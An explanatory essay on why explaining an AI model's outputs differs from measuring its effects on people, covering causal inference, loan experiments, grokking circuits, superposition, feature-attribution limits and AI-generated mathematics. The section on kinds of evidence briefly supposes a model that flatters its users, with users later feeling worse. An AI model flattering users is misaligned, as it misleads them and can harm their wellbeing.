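# The gap between understanding AI outputs and knowing their effects on people's lives

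## From a model's output to a change in someone's life

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems score loan applications, read medical scans, sort job candidates and answer questions from the public. A system's output is what it returns for a given input, such as a score, a label, a text or an action. An explanation states why the system gave that output, in terms a person can follow and test. An effect is the difference between what happened to a person with the system in use and what would have happened without it. Explaining a system's output does not establish the system's effect on people, and much research on AI does only one of the two.

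We have a limited understanding of how the most widely used AI systems produce their outputs and how those outputs affect people's lives. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that the inner workings of the underlying models are poorly understood. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world.

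### How a trained model comes to give an output

A machine learning developer writes a procedure that finds rules from examples, rather than writing the rules directly as in ordinary software. In most current systems, the result is a neural network, a large mathematical function made up of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and passes a result to the next layer. The weights are most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. A large model has billions of parameters.

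Training sets a model's parameters. The developer supplies data and an objective, usually a numerical measure of error. An algorithm runs the network on some examples, computes the error, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats with more examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, observes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Because nobody chose the individual parameter values, their meanings can't be looked up.

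A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, and build a product around it with a chat window, filters and web access. Because its training data is broad, the model is general-purpose and can summarise a contract, write software or discuss a rash. Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. This text reads like an explanation, but researchers need a separate test of its faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects what actually caused the answer.

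### What comes after the output

A model's output comes partway through a longer series of steps. Training data and an objective determine the model's parameters, which combine with a new input to determine the internal computation that produces the output. Someone may add an explanation of the output. A person or institution then makes a decision that changes what happens to the people it concerns. Many such outcomes together produce an effect on a population, though that effect is not always a simple sum.

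The steps from a model's objective to its effect on someone's life are only loosely connected. The objective may reward a proxy label, a measurable stand-in for what users care about, such as clicks in place of interest. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks with identical outputs can carry out very different computations, with one relying on a sound pattern and the other on a shortcut that fails in new conditions. The official who receives an output can ignore it, and an applicant refused by one lender may borrow from another.

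For this reason, three questions that people often confuse have separate answers: why the model gave an output, whether that output is right, and what it changed for the person.

A model's output results from its input, parameters and training data, and interpretability researchers look there for the reasons behind it. In mechanistic interpretability, they study the computations inside a network and test their explanations by intervening on those computations. Judging whether the output is correct requires comparing it with the facts, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Its effect depends on what people would have done without it. A correct diagnosis changes nothing for a patient whose doctor had already reached it, and a wrong one does no harm if the doctor rejects it.

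In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland separated searching for the causes of a given effect from measuring the effects of a given cause, and argued that statistics is most useful for measuring effects. Explaining a model's output means searching for its causes, while finding out what the output did to someone means measuring its effects. Skill at one only partly carries over to the other.

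Policy has emphasised explanation, which has become a guiding principle in texts such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman reviewed how organisations use explanation methods and concluded that the methods mostly help engineers debug models, while insight into wider social impact is neglected. She cites the algorithm that assigned exam results to students in England based partly on their schools' past performance. The rule was simple, but students still protested in cities around the country because of how it affected them.

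### What counts as an effect

Let Y stand for some outcome that matters to a person, such as income a year from now. In the notation of Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, Y(1) is the value the outcome takes if the person receives a treatment and Y(0) the value it takes if they do not. Here the treatment is the use of an AI system, and the effect on person i is

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

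Researchers can observe only one of the two values for each person. If someone went through the system, researchers can record Y(1) but not Y(0), the outcome that person would have had without it. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents the values in a table with two columns and one row for each person, and researchers can observe only half of them. Collecting more data of the same kind adds rows, but half the values are still missing, and researchers have to make an assumption to fill them in.

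The problem is harder to overcome for people than for machines, as two of Holland's examples help to show. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off may well believe they know the state of the room both ways, because the room stays much the same from one minute to the next. A pupil who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course cannot go back and spend that year on the old one. A trained model is like the room because its parameters stay fixed, so a researcher can run it on an application, change one entry, run it again and compare the outputs (a chatbot that picks its words partly at random needs several runs of each version). The applicant, like the pupil, cannot go back and live through the same period with a different decision. This difference partly explains why causal claims about models are so much easier to test than causal claims about the people the models reach.

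For people, the usual way round is to give up on the individual and estimate an average. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

and different people can supply the two terms on the right. If chance decides who gets the system, the two groups are alike on average beforehand, and the gap between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect. Something goes missing in the exchange. A system that raises the income of half its users by 100 and lowers that of the other half by 100 has an average effect of zero.

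Y(0), the outcome without the system, also needs to be defined. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to another cause, and "without the system" could mean a human clerk, an older program or no service at all.

### A refused loan

Take an invented lender that scores applicants by adding up points and grants a loan at 600 or above. One applicant scores 580. Her record includes a late payment, for which the rule subtracts 35 points, so that without it her score would be

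580 + 35 = 615,

and she would have had the loan. A deduction for a late payment is Newman's own example of what a credit-scoring system might usefully tell a user. As an explanation of the output it is complete. The points simply add, so taking away the late payment disturbs nothing else in the sum, and anybody can check the arithmetic. Neural networks rarely allow anything so clean.

But the explanation compares two scores, while the effect of the refusal is the difference between the applicant's life after it and the life she would have had with the loan. Suppose that a year after the refusal she has 900 a month left after paying her debts. With the loan, she might have repaired the car she drives to work and had 1,000, in which case the refusal cost her 100 a month. Or the repayments might have left her with only 800, in which case the refusal saved her 100 a month. The lender's file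 is the same in both cases. If the clerk whom the scoring rule replaced would also have refused her, then the switch from clerk to rule had no effect on her, even though the refusal itself may have hurt her.

A lender can check the arithmetic behind a credit score of 580 and still not know whether the score was right. The score forecasts repayment, and the lender learns about repayment only from the people it lends to. Applicants below the cut-off leave no repayment record, so the lender could misjudge them for years without finding out.

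*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes an experiment with a South African lender, which took part because its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The company made four-month loans at an annual rate of 200% and rejected half of its new applicants. Loan officers sorted the rejected applications into hopeless and marginal ones. For some of the marginal ones, a computer then displayed a randomly chosen instruction to approve the application or keep it rejected. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, gives the sample as 787 applicants.

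Six to twelve months later, the applicants whom the computer had picked for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs. They had higher incomes, and their households had gone hungry less often. The findings on mental health are less clear. Karlan and Zinman found a harmful effect on depression and stress taken together, while a summary by J-PAL, a centre for randomised trials on poverty, reports fewer symptoms of depression among men despite more perceived stress. There was some evidence that the extra loans were profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary ones. For these applicants, refusal did harm on average, and the lender's standard was probably too strict even on commercial grounds. Studying the scoring formula could not have shown this. The result covers one market, a fairly short follow-up and only people near the margin, so it shouldn't be assumed to hold for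 every applicant with a score of 580.

The experiment also showed that decisions can differ from a computer's output. Management told the loan officers to follow the computer in every case, but they approved only 53% of the applications it marked for approval, because they had financial incentives to avoid risk. Simply comparing the two groups therefore understates the effect of a loan on someone who actually got one. Karlan and Zinman note that roughly doubling the difference between the groups corrects for this.

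### From one applicant to a district

Individual effects add up to a population effect only if one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Wang and colleagues list this "no interference" condition among the basic assumptions of the framework and give vaccination as a case where it fails, because a person's risk of infection depends on who else is vaccinated. Person i's outcome then depends on everyone's treatment, Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ), and the pair Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) no longer covers all the possibilities.

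Credit can work in the same way, since borrowers spend money in local shops and some hire their neighbours. In October 2010, the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh abruptly halted microfinance, the business of small loans to poor households. Lenders with money tied up in the state ran short of funds and lent less elsewhere, and outstanding microloans across India fell by about a fifth, or more than a billion dollars. In *Measuring the Equilibrium Impacts of Credit*, Breza and Kinnan (2018) compared districts outside Andhra Pradesh that had relied on the affected lenders with districts that had borrowed as much from less affected ones. Daily wages for casual labour, household wage earnings and household consumption all fell in the first group. Because wages fell, labourers who had never borrowed may have lost income too. Breza and Kinnan found no such effect in large cities.

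This was a sudden withdrawal of credit from whole districts, a much larger shock than a change of cut-off at one lender, so the size of its effect should not be used to estimate the effect of such a change. It is still a warning about method, because a trial that randomises applicants within one town compares people who share the same shops and employers, and so would not detect a fall in everyone's wages.

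### What each kind of evidence can observe

Neither of these credit studies concerns a neural network, and neither needed to, because both start at the decision. Research on models mostly stops before that point. Barez and colleagues sort the methods used in this research by the claims they can support. Tests on many inputs establish what a model does on those inputs. Attribution methods estimate which parts of an input most influence the output. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, can show that the activity contains certain information, but not that the model uses it. To support a causal claim, researchers have to alter the activity and see whether the output changes. Even then, the mechanism they find may be one of several.

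| Kind of evidence | What it can observe | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of learning | How data and objective constrain the solutions that training can reach | Which solution a given model contains; everything after the output |
| Case reports from science and mathematics | Outputs that experts could check, sometimes before anyone knew the reason for them | How often such successes occur; most effects on people |
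| Laboratory experiments on models | Internal computation, and how the output shifts when researchers alter it | Decisions and outcomes |
| Experiments with people | How an output or an explanation changes a decision, usually in a set task | What the decision does to anyone later |
| Audits of systems in use | Outputs, decisions and recorded outcomes, compared across groups | What would have happened to each person otherwise |
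| Randomised trials | Average differences in outcome between people with and without a system | The computation responsible; often the spillover onto others |
| Usage records | What people ask for and receive, on a large scale | The same people's lives without the system |
| Studies that change a mechanism in a model and then follow its users | Computation, output and human response in one design | Whether the result holds for other models and other populations |

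Explaining a model's output and measuring a change in people's lives does not show that one caused the other. A laboratory may explain why one model flatters its users on a set of test prompts, and a trial may find that people who spent a month with a later version of the product felt worse. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to show that the same mechanism operated in those people's conversations with the later version, and that their mood would have been different without it.

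## Theory: why training yields solutions without explanations

Training gives developers a model but no explanation of how it works, because training measures only how wrong the model's outputs are. A simple solution and a convoluted one score the same if they give the same answers.

### What gradient descent rewards

The algorithm that shifts a network's parameters to reduce its error is usually a form of gradient descent. For every parameter, it works out how the error, or loss, would change if that parameter rose slightly, and moves the parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, the update is

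θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

A model with one parameter is enough to show the procedure. Suppose it predicts y by multiplying x by w, and the only training example has x = 2 and y = 6. Starting from w = 1, the model predicts 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the error. A step size of 0.05 moves w to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. With more steps, w approaches 3.

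The procedure is the same for a large language model, whose loss grows when the model gives the actual next word a low probability. The loss depends on the parameters only through the outputs, so two settings of the parameters that produce identical outputs on the training data have the same loss, and gradient descent doesn't favour the one a person could read. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, but small weights aren't necessarily readable. Opacity therefore comes from the usual objective and isn't inevitable in neural networks. Barez and colleagues list methods that train for readability, for instance by forcing most weights to zero.

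In the one-parameter model, the list of weights is also the explanation, because a reader can see from it that the model multiplies by three. A list of a few hundred thousand weights still describes the solution completely, since anyone who has it can compute every output exactly. But without running the model, a person reading the list could not tell which inputs the model will get wrong or what it would do with an unfamiliar one.

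Statisticians were arguing about this trade-off before neural networks became dominant. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman divided statisticians into a data-modelling culture and an algorithmic one. Data modellers write down an equation for how nature produced the data, such as a straight line plus random noise, and estimate its coefficients, each of which has a meaning. Algorithmic modellers treat nature's process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on data they have held back. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the data-modelling culture and thought this had harmed the field. He argued that if the equation fits the world badly, its coefficients describe the equation and provide little information about the world. Bradley Efron, another statistician, replied in a published comment that the paper looked like an argument for black boxes and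 against scientific insight.

Today's general-purpose models come almost entirely from the algorithmic culture. Breiman's complaint about badly fitting equations still applies to explanations of these models. If a readable explanation fits a model badly, people who study it learn little about the model.

### A small network that learned to add

Researchers have decoded a few small networks completely enough to see what kind of solution gradient descent finds. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the best-known case began when a member of an OpenAI team went on holiday and forgot to stop training a small network on arithmetic. At that point, the network had memorised its training examples but was failing on new ones. When someone next checked, it was getting the new ones right. The team called this late improvement "grokking" but did not say what the network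 had learned.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, answered that question for a still simpler network. They trained it to do addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right and most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This later rise did not happen in runs without a penalty such as weight decay.

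The network turns numbers into waves. The calculation is small enough to follow by hand if 7 replaces 113. When the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced equally round a circle, each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 lies at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. These angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. This is the right answer, because 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

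The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, so it can't add the angles directly. On the account that Nanda and colleagues give, it multiplies these values and combines them according to a rule from school trigonometry. Writing w for 2π/7, the same 51.4 degrees expressed in radians,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

For 3 and 5 this gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, and a matching rule gives a sine of about 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees. The network then scores every candidate answer c by

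cos(w(a + b − c)),

which amounts to turning back from the sum by the angle of c. If c is right, the turn ends at zero, where the cosine has its highest value, 1.

With a single wave, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the network adds up several waves that go round the circle at different speeds. For a wave that goes round k times, w becomes 2πk/7. The scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7 are as follows.

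| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Wave with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Wave with k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

All the waves peak together at 1 and largely cancel everywhere else. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five waves, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

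The formula could still be a coincidence, so the researchers tested it. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. When they replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss fell. That sum accounted for 95% of the variation in the original scores.

### How long the decoding took

Neel Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he saw what the network was doing, then spent another week or two refining the account. A programmer can write the same function in one line. Going by the layer sizes in the paper, the network has roughly 226,000 weights, compared with billions in a large language model. It did only one thing, and Nanda knew the right answer to every possible input. Even so, he wrote in his review of the project, attached to the post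 *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, that some details of the model remained unclear to him.

Other researchers had similar trouble with an even simpler network that had no attention layer, the part of a language model that moves information between words. In a note on the LessWrong forum post *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, one of the post's writers was surprised that the construction had taken so long to find, given how many people had worked on the problem over 18 months.

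Nor has the account stayed settled. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and concluded that many of them did not add angles as Nanda's "Clock" did. Their "Pizza" networks took the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and worked out the answer from its direction. The score then becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

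which still peaks at the right answer but shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle. In the case of 3 + 5 modulo 7 with the slowest wave, the right answer scores 0.62 and its nearest rivals 0.39. If the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint falls near the centre and its direction is hard to read. Several circles together can make up for this. When the researchers cut one Pizza network down to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. Quanta Magazine reports that only about 40% of the algorithms the team found were versions of the Clock or the Pizza, and that the team could not decipher the rest.

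Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between Clock and Pizza networks. They studied one network of each kind, both published by Zhong and colleagues, and looked at whole groups of neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. They also prove that the Clock's middle step cannot arise if each neuron adds one wave in *a* to one wave in *b* and treats the two inputs symmetrically. They report that trained networks nearly always meet these conditions. If they are right, the Clock is a possible algorithm that ordinary training does not produce. The final scores peak at the right answer on either account, so the disagreement is about the steps in between.

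Both teams had every weight of the same two networks but drew different conclusions about how those networks add, so having the weights did not settle the explanation. Research continues, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes mathematically how two-layer networks learn and use such waves.

Addition circuits also appear in networks trained on more than addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses the same base-ten mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This mechanism consists of several parallel computations that identify a single answer only in combination.

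### Many solutions that fit equally well

Nanda told AXRP that the five frequencies in his network were "basically arbitrary". There are 56 to choose from, which makes about 3.8 million possible sets of five. Many of these would presumably work as well as the set the network learned. Two networks that use different sets have quite different weights but can give the same answer to every sum.

Modular addition has one right answer for every input, so a choice among perfect solutions affects nobody. Credit, hiring and medicine are different, because the best available models make mistakes and can make them on different people. Take two models that are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Each is wrong on 100 of them. On a yes-or-no question, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so if they share m of their mistakes, they disagree on

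100 + 100 − 2m

cases. With no shared mistakes, that comes to 200. If the mistakes were independent, about 10 would coincide and the models would disagree on about 180. Accuracy gives a lender no reason to choose one model over the other, yet for up to 200 applicants the choice decides whether they get the loan.

Breiman called this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. He illustrated it with the problem of choosing the best five predictors out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and many of the resulting equations will usually fit almost as well as the best one but imply that different variables are important. Reporting only the best equation makes its list of important variables look far more certain than it is.

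For neural networks, the solution that training finds can depend on the random numbers it starts from. Zhong and colleagues reported that small changes to these starting values or to the training settings led to different algorithms on the same data. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the differences were smaller than they seemed in the networks that both teams studied, and an explanation of one network would then apply to others. The 200 loans would still be disputed, because models can give different outputs even when they use the same algorithm.

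### More concepts than neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a network harder to decode than if researchers could label each neuron with one concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more concepts than they have neurons by representing concepts as overlapping patterns of activity across many neurons.

Three concepts can share two neurons in this way. Draw the activity of the neurons as a point on a plane, with one neuron on each axis, and give each concept an arrow, the three arrows being 120 degrees apart:

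(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

The next layer measures how strongly a concept is present by projecting the activity onto that concept's arrow. If only the concept at (1, 0) is present, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. A layer that sets negative values to zero then leaves only the correct concept. If all three concepts are present at once, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works only when concepts seldom occur together. This is true of most concepts in text; few sentences are about both knitting and tax law, for example. A layer with thousands of neurons can fit far more arrows than neurons, all nearly at right angles to each other.

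In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the others. When the features were rare, the networks kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon. Gradient descent can find such a packing without anyone specifying it, at least in a toy problem. Barez and colleagues list superposition, as this packing is called, among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. Whether current large models fit the hypothesis is a question for laboratory experiments.

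If the hypothesis holds, reading one neuron at a time is misleading. In the example with two neurons, the one on the horizontal axis changes its activity for all three concepts, so no single label fits it. But superposition can't be the whole difficulty, because according to the LessWrong post, researchers found the network that learned to add hard to decode even though it had no superposition.

### Opaque to whom

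People who call a system a black box can mean several things. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes a 2009 definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything about it that bears on knowledge. On this definition, a system can be opaque to an applicant and clear to the lender, or opaque this year and clear the next. Humphreys also allowed for a stronger case, in which the person's own limits make such knowledge impossible.

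Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments may keep a system secret, and a person who sees the code may lack the training to read it. Opacity can also come from machine learning itself, because of its scale and how it handles inputs. The source affects which remedies work. A law that forces a lender to publish its points table ends the secrecy, and an expert can help an applicant who can't read code. If the lender uses a large neural network, publishing all the weights would leave the applicant and the expert about equally unable to understand how it reaches its decisions.

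Müller classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Opacity is "shallow" if the people affected don't know what the system does but the institution could find out, "standard" if the analysts don't know either, and "deep" if the analysts cannot possibly know. Nanda's network moved out of the standard category after a few weeks of work. For large models, that work may be infeasible in practice even if it is possible in principle. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a competent analyst may be unable to work through so many weights and connections, and that developers may replace a model within weeks or months, before anyone can finish reviewing it.

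Müller also argues that people who ask why a bank rejected their loan application usually want a justification, meaning reasons that would make the decision right. Even a perfect account of the computation might not provide one. An applicant who learns that her score fell because certain neurons were active can't tell from that whether she deserved the loan.

### What feature attribution can and cannot establish

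Because few people can decode a network, many turn to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. A common form, feature attribution, gives each input, such as income or the number of credit accounts, a number that represents its contribution to the output. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare a case with a baseline, such as the average of the training data or an input of all zeros. Both are "complete", meaning the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the baseline.

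An attribution method can satisfy completeness and still leave out what a person needs to know. For example, two hypothetical credit models use only an applicant's number of accounts, x. One awards 10x points and the other 30x − 5x². Both give 40 points to an applicant with four accounts and zero to someone with none. With zero accounts as the baseline, any complete method must therefore attribute 40 points to her accounts in both models. But a fifth account would raise her score to 50 in the first model and lower it to 25 in the second, so the attribution can't help her decide whether to open one.

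*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a general version of this. It treats the user's question as a hypothesis test in which the user sees only the attribution and must decide, for example, whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The user's score is the worst-case probability of being right when the output would rise, plus the worst-case probability of being right when it would fall. Someone who ignores the attribution and guesses "raise" with probability p scores p + (1 − p) = 1. The paper proves that no way of using a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher score if the class of models is rich enough, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Linear here means that if a model merely adds up separate functions of its features, the attribution treats each feature as if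 it stood alone.

The mistake has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated near-zero attributions as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. An attribution of zero does not generally show that the output is insensitive to the feature.

The theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so it does not show that SHAP is wrong about any particular model. For linear models, most attribution methods give the right answer. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. For very small changes in a feature, the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to that feature) does better than more elaborate methods.

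The proposed remedy is to state the question precisely and then run the model many times with the relevant input changed. Answering the applicant's question takes one extra run, with five accounts instead of four. The method requires access to the model, which applicants seldom have, and a complicated question may require a great many runs.

Having many equally good models causes a separate problem for attribution. Suppose two features nearly always move together, such as income and rent, and one good model relies on income while another, just as accurate, relies on rent. A ranking faithful to each model must put income first for one and rent first for the other, so it cannot also be stable, meaning the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two features unordered, which makes the ranking incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked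 proof, proves that this holds for all feature rankings under such conditions. A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore give an applicant a different main reason each time, even though each reason is faithful to that month's model.

### Whether a readable model would do as well

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks much of this trouble is avoidable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that on tabular data, where each column already means something, readable models often predict as well as complicated ones. One of her example models uses three rules, based on age, sex and number of earlier offences, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use.

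Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanation itself. An explanation that agreed with the black box in every case could replace it, while one that sometimes disagrees misdescribes the model in those cases, and the user may not know which they are. The Rashomon effect complicates attribution but supports her position. She reasons that when a great many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to understand.

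Rudin's argument is strong for loans, bail and many medical risk scores, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box. Wood and Rebera leave small models out of their discussion of opacity because such models may be transparent. But the argument depends on the kind of data. A single pixel or word means little apart from its context, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can summarise a contract or hold a conversation. For images, Rudin herself proposes neural networks with a more readable structure, which are harder to build than a rule list. Her argument therefore does little to make the general-purpose models behind chatbots less opaque.

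A readable model can also be a bad one. Anyone can follow three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences, but people will still disagree about whether a court should treat a man differently from a woman with the same record. With a readable model, they can at least see that sex is a factor and debate it openly.

### The charge of a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues object to holding machines to a standard of explanation that people do not meet. A judge can't report what happened in her brain when she decided on a sentence. She gives reasons, and the law generally accepts them. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if such reasons are good enough from a judge, it is unfair to reject a machine because nobody can trace its inner workings.

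Müller grants that people are not very good at explaining themselves. But he replies that critics of opaque systems mostly want some degree of justification, not full transparency, and that society demands this of people too. It demands little for everyday choices and much more for court judgments and safety-critical work. He adds that nobody has to expect a machine to give reasons as a moral agent would. The aim is that the official who relies on the output can explain her own decision, and "the system said so" does not meet the standard that already applies to her.

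There are also reasons to hold a machine to a somewhat higher standard. If a lender has 50 loan officers, an applicant whom one of them misjudges may do better with another, but a single model repeats its mistake with every similar applicant. The higher standard is also easier to meet, at least in part, because an auditor can rerun a model on an altered application, whereas a loan officer who sees the same file twice will remember it.

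The objection still holds against anyone who would reject a system only because it is opaque. When the alternative is a clerk whose decisions are just as hard to explain, we can't settle which of them should decide by comparing explanations. Comparing what happens to applicants under each would give better evidence.

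## Case reports from science and mathematics: results that came before the reasons

In some fields, people can know that a result is correct long before anyone can say why. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing what produced it, engineers can measure an unfamiliar circuit, and doctors can try a blood test on patients whose diagnosis they already know. A lender, by contrast, never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

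### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its unreleased models. They form 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most manuscripts took about three hours of computing each at the level of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model's success rate can't be calculated from these numbers.

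One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859 and still unproved, is that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The model's weaker claim is that no zero has a real part above 7/8. If that is true, the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x grows roughly like x^(7/8) at worst, compared with x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For x = 10¹⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is an error of about 10¹⁴ instead of 10⁸. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Mathematicians had not confirmed the claim when OpenAI released it. Once they do, anyone can use the 7/8 bound in other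 arguments without having read the proof.

### Verified and understood

For many of the results, OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. A human referee may skim the later pages of a long proof, but the computer applies the same rules to every step.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, because the two can differ in small ways. When Lean subtracts counting numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The school rule a − b + b = a then fails, because 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A translator who forgets this may produce a valid proof of a different theorem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that mathematicians also have to assess a formalised result's assumptions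 and significance.

A proof can pass all these checks without anyone understanding it. For example, consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 always add up to a square, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Lean can certify the one line of algebra that verifies this rule: adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². But Lean doesn't supply the drawing that explains it, in which three small squares fit in an L-shape against a single square, then five fit against those, and the figure stays square every time. Someone who has seen the drawing may think of wrapping layers round a cube, which leads to 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64, or 4³. Understanding a proof roughly means having an idea that carries over in this way.

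Readers of the October manuscripts have had trouble finding such ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He said that if it had reached him as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* says other researchers reported nonsensical explanations and work that people had already done. OpenAI gave summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families and did not publish its prompts, so readers have little evidence of how the model reached a result.

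Mathematicians can sometimes build on results like these, although some conclude that nobody can. In May 2026, OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and it says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that this work has already inspired further developments. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but a correct proof does contain something to extract, and people have often extracted ideas from badly written proofs.

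### The results without a formal proof

Tom's Hardware counted only about 300 results with Lean proofs. Outlets count results, families and manuscripts differently, so it is unclear how many results lack one. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, and promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

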